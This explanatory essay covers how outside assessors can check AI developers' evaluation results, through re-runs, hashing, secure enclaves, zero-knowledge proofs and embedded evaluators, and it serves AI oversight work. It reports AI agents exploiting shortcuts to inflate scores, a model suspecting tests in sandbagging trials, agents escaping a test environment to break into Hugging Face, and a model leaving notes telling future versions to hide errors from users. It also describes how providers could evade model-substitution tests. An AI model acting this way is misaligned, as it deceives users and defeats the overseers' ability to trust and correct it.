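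Suppose the model solves 60% of 100 fresh tasks, compared with 68% of the public ones. The standard error of the difference is 5.3 points, so the drop could easily be chance. With 500 fresh tasks, the same drop would be 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The tasks also have to be independent of each other. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times as large once he allowed for questions that share a passage.

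A real drop in score on fresh tasks may only mean that those tasks are harder. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared scores on public and hidden puzzles. A program called icecuber fell from 39% to 17%, Claude 3.5 from 21% to 14%, and GPT-4o from 9% to 5%, while an entry by Ryan Greenblatt rose from 42% to 43%. On its own, icecuber's drop looks like the result of fitting the program to the public puzzles, but two of the other three entries also fell. An assessor should therefore run several models on both sets and look for one that drops much more than the rest.

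ARC Prize now has detailed rules for this kind of test. It keeps two hidden sets, each with 120 tasks in the second version of the benchmark, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It uses the private set for its competition and the semi-private set for commercial models, because running those models means sending the tasks to the companies' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to retain the data, but admits that tasks may still leak. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

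ARC Prize runs the commercial models itself and publishes the results within 30 days of a model's release, so a company can't suppress a bad score. It accepts money and computing credits from companies whose models it tests, but it discloses this support and gives donors no access to the hidden tasks. Its main statistical weakness is that each published score comes from a single run, with a spending limit of $10,000. More runs would reduce the random error but would cost more and expose the tasks again.

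Outside teams can also submit their own programs. If ARC Prize selects one, it reads the code, runs the program on the semi-private tasks and accepts the score if it is close enough to the program's score on the public tasks. The permitted gap is 10 percentage points for the first version of the benchmark, 3 for the second and 15 for the third, because how closely the public and hidden tasks match in difficulty varies by version. The 3-point limit is strict. If the 120 hidden tasks were a random draw, the measured score of a program with a true score of 50% would have a standard error of 4.6 points and would fall outside the limit about half the time. ARC Prize closely matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce the error.

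ARC Prize also watches for leaks by tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a shrinking gap can mean models have learned the hidden tasks. This works poorly for the strongest models, because the gap shrinks anyway as both scores approach 100%.

An assessor without held-out tasks can check whether the 72% result reproduces, but can't tell whether it reflects skill or memorized answers.

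### 7. Read the transcripts

A score can reproduce exactly because the model cheats the same way every time. OpenAI gives METR's test of GPT-5.4 as an example. The first calculation gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR's reviewers read the transcripts and removed successes that exploited shortcuts.

Nobody can read every transcript of a large test, so it matters which ones the assessor picks. The 60 tasks whose result changed are a good start, since they may explain the gap. The assessor should also read a random sample of the other successes, which may involve cheating, and of the other failures, which may come from broken tasks or from a model that refused to answer. The highest-scoring runs should get extra attention, because *Identical Runs, Different Results* found rule-breaking disproportionately often among them.

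Some problems don't show in a model's visible output. When Apollo Research, a testing organisation, tested GPT-5.5, it gave the model a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of the samples its private reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test. OpenAI let Apollo see that reasoning. Assessors with ordinary access can't see it, so they can't rule out that a low score was deliberate.

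If the developer keeps its own transcripts secret, the assessor can find cheating in the re-run but can't tell whether the developer counted similar solutions as successes.

### 8. Publish item-level results

The assessor should publish the result of every run on every task, with the settings and, where possible, the transcripts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be normal practice because it lets others reproduce, audit and compare results.

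An assessor without item-level results can partly make up for them by repeating the test. In the example, 60 changed tasks correspond to a standard deviation of 1.1 points per run. If the assessor estimated that standard deviation from repeated runs, the four-point gap would again give a *z* of about 2.6, assuming the developer's run was subject to the same variation.

Only the developer's item-level results can show where the difference comes from. With just the two totals, the developer and the assessor can each keep blaming the other's setup. If 25 of the 40 lost tasks ran out of time, the developer probably used a longer time limit. If most of them involve the same piece of software, the assessor may have installed the wrong version. If the developer left out tasks or scored some differently, a task-by-task comparison will show it.

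For hidden tasks, the assessor can publish each task's identifying number and whether the model solved it, while withholding the task's text. This is enough for a paired test, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether the tasks were fair.

### Does the score support the safety claim?

In the example, the assessor scored 68% under the developer's settings, compared with the developer's 72%. Both scores are below 80%, so the lower one would strengthen the developer's argument if it depended only on the score under those settings. But the argument is about what the model can do, and the assessor's own setup reached 84%. With a standard error of 3.3 points, the model's true score could still be below 80%, but the developer no longer has good evidence that it is.

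Sometimes an outsider can't repeat the test at all. In 2025, OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company's paper on the tests, explains that testing only the released version would miss what an attacker could create by fine-tuning it, or training it further. OpenAI therefore did its own fine-tuning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company reported that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even then the model did not reach the level OpenAI calls High.

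OpenAI asked METR and other outside assessors to review this work instead of repeating it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so an outside attempt probably wouldn't have shown the worst case. This is fair, because a low score from a weaker attempt would have been falsely reassuring. But the argument applies to the fine-tuning, not to the tests that followed. OpenAI could have let an assessor run some of those tests on the fine-tuned model, which would have checked the scores using far fewer resources than a full repeat.

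The Frontier Model Forum points out that a review can find a bad test design but not a mistake in running the test. OpenAI limited the review described in METR (2025) mostly to suggestions for better elicitation and additional tests that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. At the start, METR received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way.

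The review still led to improvements. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. One recommendation was to check ProtocolQA more thoroughly. This test measures how well models find errors in biology protocols. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI re-ran all the models on a corrected version.

METR's contract required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

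METR also asked what results would count as High. OpenAI first described a holistic judgement, then said it had internal preregistered thresholds for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them. Without the thresholds, an outsider who reproduced every score could not tell whether the scores supported OpenAI's conclusion. METR suggests that developers could keep updating their thresholds, provided they share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

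## Proving which model was tested and that records were not altered

An assessor who re-runs a developer's test usually reaches the model through an API, an internet service that takes a prompt and returns the model's answer. The assessor names the model they want but can't see which one replies. To save money, the provider may use a smaller model or a quantised copy, whose numbers are rounded to take up less memory. It may also send requests to another model when the requested one is busy. The developer may have run its own test on a checkpoint that it never released. If the developer hands over its transcripts, the assessor can't tell by reading them whether anyone has edited them.

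### Comparing the answers of two models

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it rarely gives the same long answer twice, but its answers follow a pattern that differs from those of other models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to compare these patterns. The assessor sends 25 prompts about ten times each to both the API and a reference copy of the model, such as the one Meta publishes for each of its Llama models.

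The assessor then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the reference copy agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the API at 14, and one from each at 10. The distance between the two sets is

12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6

If the same model had written both sets, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the assessor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the API is probably not serving the reference model.

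In simulations, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions with a median success rate of 77.4%. It always detected a swap between models from different families, but it distinguished Llama 3.1's small and large versions only 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial Llama services in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's versions. A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty, since a company may have set up the sampling wrongly. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the company saw no results before publication.

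*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to evade such tests. With smaller models, the test caught 8-bit quantised copies less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues' median is higher, probably in part because it also covers coarser rounding and watermarks. With larger models, a provider could escape detection by sending only 20% of requests to the quantised copy. The average difference between the two sets of answers is then a fifth as large, and because the test squares that difference, the distance falls to 4% of its former value. The assessor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

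A substitution that is hard to detect may also have little effect on the score. The large Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. But quantisation lowered the small model's score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%.

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test. Testers can make their questions harder to recognise by writing prompts that resemble ordinary use.

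Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model. They can compare an API's answers with its earlier ones to see whether the model has changed, or compare a reseller with the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared resellers with official services and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates, on 16 models, a newer test that also estimates the share of requests a reseller diverts. Neither comparison can show that the official service runs the checkpoint the developer tested.

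### Fixing the records before the draw

The developer can help by publishing a hash of each record before it knows which records the assessor will check. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The developer can therefore keep a transcript secret and still prove later that it hasn't changed the transcript since publishing the hash.

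Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tasks and the model solves 700. The developer rewrites 20 failures as successes and reports 72%. The two sides then proceed as follows:

1. **Save the records.** The developer saves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the harness, the tasks and the transcripts, and numbers the transcripts from 1 to 1,000. It adds a random string to each one, so that nobody can guess a short transcript and confirm the guess by hashing it.
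2. **Hash them.** The developer hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash is left, called the root. With 1,000 transcripts, this takes ten rounds.
3. **Publish the hashes.** The developer publishes the root, the hashes of the weights, harness and tasks, and a list showing which tasks the model passed. Anyone can add up the list. It should go into a public log that outsiders copy, so that the developer can't replace it later.
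4. **Reveal the seed.** Only now does the assessor reveal a random number, the seed. A public lottery draw held after step 3 works well, because third parties then don't have to trust the assessor either.
5. **Draw the transcripts.** Both sides enter the seed into the same public program, which turns it into a list of transcript numbers.
6. **Open them.** The developer hands over those transcripts, with the ten further hashes needed to get from each one to the root. If the calculation doesn't end at the published root, somebody has changed the transcript since step 3.
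7. **Recompute them.** The assessor runs the model again on the recorded inputs, compares the answers and grades them again.

If the developer knew the seed before step 3, it could give the 20 altered transcripts numbers that the draw would miss.

By the formula the nuclear inspectors use, 139 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 altered transcripts. A developer that wants a high score has no reason to alter transcripts it reports as failures, so the assessor can draw only from the 720 reported successes, where 100 checks give the same chance. If the developer would prefer a low score, the assessor should draw from the reported failures instead. If only five of the 1,000 transcripts were altered, the same chance of finding one would take 451 checks, but five alterations change the score by only half a percentage point.

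Step 6 detects only changes made after publication. If the Moscow laboratory had published a root in 2015, WADA would have noticed the alterations of January 2019 immediately. But it would not have noticed results that the laboratory falsified before recording them, which step 7 is meant to catch. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) ranks a record that resists tampering only after publication below one that nobody could have fabricated beforehand.

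### What the developer has to log

To recompute an answer, the assessor needs more than the prompt and the reply. The log has to contain:

- the exact weights, including how far the developer rounded them;
- the whole input, including any hidden instructions;
- everything that tools returned, since a web page may have changed by the time of the check;
- the sampling settings and the seed for the model's random choices;
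- the software version, the type of processor and how many requests it handled at once;
- the grader, with its version and instructions.

Even rerunning the same prompt on the same model may not reproduce the original answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that ordinary model arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the software and on how many requests the computer processes together. A small difference in a total can change which token the model picks, which then changes everything after it. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness switched off, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

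The assessor can check a recorded answer by feeding it back into the model and calculating how likely the model was to choose each token. Rounding changes these probabilities only slightly, but a forged answer will probably contain tokens the model would almost never choose. The two sides should agree beforehand how large a difference to accept.

The developer must not choose the seed for the model's random sampling. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, trying ten seeds gives a 97% chance of at least one success, and the successful transcript will match exactly when it is recomputed. The assessor should supply the seeds, or both sides can calculate them from the task numbers and a public random number drawn before the run.

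The assessor also needs the weights for step 7, and few companies will share them. A developer can run the recomputation on its own machines while the assessor watches, but then the assessor has to trust those machines.

### Secure processors

Some processors can run a program in a protected area called an enclave, which encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a key that depends on that secret. This signed statement is called a hardware attestation. An assessor can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hash with the hash of the program they expected.

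*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for evaluations. The developer and the auditor each verify the attestation, then send the model and the test to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks to the result. A public log stores the statement. An enclave that serves customers can then load a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. This solves the substitution problem for those customers, who know that the model answering them is the one that got the score.

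Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), rounded to 4 bits each. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was therefore 2.2 times as expensive as the unprotected machine and about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The 21.7 times in their introduction compares the GPU with the unprotected machine.)

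Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which slow inference much less. Cai and colleagues found that using the enclave on Nvidia's H100 reduced throughput by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 27–30% longer for a 30-billion-parameter model.

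In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an H100 enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. The test prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the assessors, from the non-profit AVERI, couldn't see the weights.

AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. It could not inspect all of the code, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much work, and it accepted this gap. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system and get exactly the same hash. Google had made the model, owned the computer, and both signed and verified the attestation. This arrangement was reasonable for a first trial, but in a dispute the assessor would want another organisation to verify the attestation.

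Even a better arrangement depends on the chip's manufacturer keeping its keys secret and not colluding with the owner of the computer. Researchers have also broken into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that a false result would require breaking all of them. But breaking just one chip is enough to leak the model or the tasks.

The other constraint is model size. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the largest models need many GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that GPU enclaves could not yet span several processors, and Trask and colleagues still list that capability as future work. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), OpenAI is working on protected processing with Microsoft, and Anthropic is doing so with Amazon, but a substantial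 gap remains between demonstrations and everyday use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince an outsider that a calculation is correct without revealing the weights. In outline, the developer's software writes out the model's whole calculation as a long list of equations and commits to all the intermediate numbers with hashes. It also encodes the numbers so that a single wrong one changes most of the encoded version. A check at a few random places will then almost certainly find an error. These places depend on the commitment, so the developer can't know them in advance. By contrast, a draw of 139 transcripts would miss a single altered one 86% of the time.

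The assessor has to trust only the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, not a chip manufacturer. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate such proofs for evaluations of many kinds of model. The developer publishes a proof that the model produced each answer, along with a hash of the model's weights. A customer can later pick an answer and demand a proof that a model with the same hash produced it. The largest language model in the paper, nanoGPT, was tiny, and every token needed a separate proof.Proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would have taken 77 hours.

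*Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a much faster proof for a similar model, on a laptop. Solberg's system, Sable, can prove a whole reply from a model more than 100,000 times as large. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles an even larger model.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token |
| nanoGPT, 2026 | 250,000 | 14 seconds |
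| Qwen2.5-32B, with Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |

Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it, but Solberg puts the cost at only 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proofs for 139 transcripts of that length would cost about $9 and take under four hours on one GPU. Transcripts of long programming tasks can be many times longer and would cost correspondingly more to prove.

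Sable has two significant drawbacks. First, it doesn't hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Second, it replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which makes the arithmetic exactly repeatable. This version's most likely next token differs from the original's at about 14% of positions. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so a developer would have to test and sell that version.

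FlashProve hides the weights. But according to Solberg, it normally checks only one token per proof, doesn't check the random choices, and accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Solberg has a competing system, so readers should treat this description with some caution. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial APIs, requires the developer to commit to the weights before producing any proofs, so the developer can't use different weights for each request.

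*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a less computationally demanding method, in which the provider hashes all the intermediate numbers but reveals only those along a path through the model. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system takes 388 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. As with the transcripts, checking only part of the calculation may catch an error but is not nearly certain to.

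These proofs cover the model's answers, but a score often depends on other programs too. In a programming test, for example, somebody has to run the code the model wrote. South and colleagues point out that proving such a score without revealing the code would also require proving that the code ran correctly.

### Registering every run

At best, these methods show that a stated computation ran on stated inputs. They can't show that the tasks were well chosen, that the developer tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, or that it disclosed its unfavourable runs. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

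Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example from a company that hashes web pages to detect changes. In 74 cases, the recorded page size was exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the company's software would read. The hashes were correct, but they probably covered only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record state whether the observation was completed, which population it came from and what was left out.

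Selective publication can exploit the same weakness. Trask and colleagues mention an AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best one. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average, even if every score came with a valid proof.

To prevent this, the developer can register every run in advance, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Before each run, the developer adds an entry to a public log with the hashes of the checkpoint, tasks and harness, the settings, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding a task. By a fixed deadline, it adds the result or the reason it stopped the run. The developer can log hashes of these details if it wants to keep them secret for a while. If the log has 27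 entries but the developer published only one score, readers will know to ask about the other 26 runs.

If the developer registers every run, reviewers can tell when some are missing from its report. Registration also shows whether the developer changed a scoring rule or an exclusion after seeing the results. It doesn't improve the tasks or show that the elicitation was adequate, although the log would show if the developer had tried only one prompt and a small token budget.

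A dishonest developer could run all 27 versions in private and register only the one that scored highest. Running that version again would remove the advantage of a lucky first run, but the developer could still have chosen a version that happens to suit those particular tasks.

An outsider can prevent secret trials by holding the test tasks and releasing them into an enclave only after the developer registers the run. The developer can't run the test without registering because it doesn't have the tasks. This doesn't work for public benchmarks, which a developer can run on its own computers as often as it likes without leaving a trace outside the company.

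## Checking from inside the company, and who decides disputes

A developer that privately tests 27 versions of a model and reports only one leaves traces. The software that assigns work to the processors keeps a list of jobs, the engineers discuss the results, and somebody pays for the computing time. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems, can look for these traces. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let such evaluators in, on very different terms.

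### What an insider can see

With the job list, the assessor can do a reconciliation like the one that reveals uncredited gold at a refinery. The assessor compares the list with the runs that the developer reported and asks about every evaluation missing from the report. Comparing only the total computing time would be too crude to reveal hidden runs. If one run of a benchmark takes 50 processor-hours, 27 runs take 1,350, which is less than 0.06% of the 2.4 million processor-hours that a company with 100,000 processors has each day. The list should also come straight from the scheduling software, because a list that the testing team compiles could omit the same runs as its report.

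An insider can also test earlier checkpoints. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Training records can be just as useful, because they can contain evidence that a customer testing the released model never sees. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

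Developers use their models for their own work, often long before release, and Apollo Research warns that a model could sabotage its successor during that time. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model works and how staff respond to an alarm. Testing the model alone cannot measure these procedures, but employees know about them and about tests that nobody wrote up. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

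Working inside the company doesn't by itself give the assessor control over the sampling. If the company picks which training run, months and employees the assessor examines, the assessor is in the same position as a grain inspector with a submitted sample. They may assess everything they received correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit can give. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

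- **Level 1** is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. It is close to the best outside testing that AI companies already allow.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information and extends the audit from the model to the company's practices. It is a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Level 3** relies less on the company's own statements and more on evidence that the auditor has verified.
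- **Level 4** is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company sets out to deceive the auditor. It is meant to be strong enough for an international treaty.

The levels describe the audit and not the company, so a Level 4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer is dangerous.

An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), shows why deception matters so much in this scale. It examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. But METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.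 The review was useful if Anthropic was honest, and Levels 1 and 2 largely have to make the same assumption about the developer.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access, with only METR in the highest. An assessor in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, does a narrow review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish it.

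OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory) and Goodfire (which specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally). METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

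| Assessor and host | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff; Anthropic's employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can interview | Code, data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports, from which OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed |
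| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, with the scope of the second still under discussion in November | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their private reasoning, selected tests and many old transcripts | After redaction, and only about released models |
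| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

Both companies have sensible reasons to withhold some information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its model architecture because the assessors may also work for other companies. Anthropic is generally willing to share such details after internal approval when there is a strong enough reason. It has also separated the embedded team from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

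The rules on interviews differ most. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This makes Apollo a poor channel for an employee who wants to report a problem without OpenAI knowing.

#### What Apollo can repeat

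*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish an approved employee's statement only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that the team ran a safety test four times and reported the most reassuring result. If Apollo finds all four runs in the job list, it doesn't need an attestation from OpenAI. Otherwise, OpenAI can confirm the statement or decline. Apollo has good reason to ask, because employees misremember things and an attestation puts the company on record. But readers have to interpret a refusal without knowing what the engineer said. If 20% of all such statements are embarrassing, and the company declines to confirm 60% of those and 10% of the harmless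 ones, then 60% of its refusals concern something embarrassing. A refusal would therefore be a reason for suspicion, though far from proof.

#### Redactions and payment

Apollo and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI won't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The promise is valuable but hard for an outsider to check, because almost any unfavourable fact about an unreleased model is also commercially sensitive.

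Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a broader power, which lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce keeps editorial control and can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

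The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will examine at least one. If that model deceived its users far more often than the released ones, the public report could not include the result. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so OpenAI's overseers would still learn of it.

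Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. Anthropic's conditions for assessors include having no stake in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its details.

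Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a possible takeover target is an awkward choice of auditor. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which usually require assessors to wait before taking a job at a company they assessed.

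### The promise of employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Critics mainly complain that OpenAI has not delivered this. Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other, and that only two of the four seem able to interview employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was now quietly withdrawing. Korbak has inside knowledge, but he may also hold a grudge, because OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety.

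But the criticism doesn't depend on him. Transluce writes in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Both statements come from parties to the agreements, who had nothing to gain by exaggerating the limits.

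OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Starting small is reasonable for a company that has never done this, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more. It is also hard to argue that employee-like access is impractical, since Anthropic, which has similar secrets, granted it to METR, one of the same assessors, a month earlier.

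Even so, most of what outsiders know about that agreement comes from Anthropic. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Outsiders won't know how narrow the redaction categories are in practice until METR publishes a report that Anthropic dislikes.

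Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because the assessors are credible and OpenAI chose to admit them, but he says the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the pilots as part of a different commitment, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

#### Conditions the evaluators have proposed

Evaluators had published their own terms before OpenAI announced the pilots. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said that assessors of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee who studies similar questions.

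Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising each assessment around a specific safety claim, which the assessor tries to verify or refute. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors have too little access or money, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, has a standard, AEF-1, for minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work.

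The Apollo agreement does not meet METR's test of private interviews, but it does better on openness. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right places little burden on the company and is useful even when access is poor, because readers can then give the conclusions less weight.

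### Six days at OpenAI

Investigators can have little time even when they have inside access. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

According to METR's report of August 2026, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three investigators had read eight hours a day for the six days, they would have had about seven seconds per item. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write more generally in *Emerging trends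 in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to search such records need evaluation themselves.

Investigators can test an AI search agent with control samples, as a mine tests a laboratory. They insert 50 messages they already know are important and count how many the agent finds. If it finds 45, it probably misses about a tenth of messages like those. They can also read a random sample of the messages the agent dismissed. If a sample of 300 contains nothing important, the 95% upper bound on the share of dismissed messages that are important is about 1%. If the agent dismissed 70,000 messages, about 700 of them could still be important. A random sample is a poor way to look for a few decisive messages, as with those deleted in Moscow.

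These limits don't discredit the inquiry, and without it outsiders would have had only OpenAI's account of the incident. But the evidence for what the investigators found is stronger than the evidence that they missed nothing, and a longer stay would have helped mainly with the latter. Apollo's four months should allow much more human reading, provided that Apollo doesn't use up the extra time by adding questions.

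### How the arrangements compare with an assay exchange

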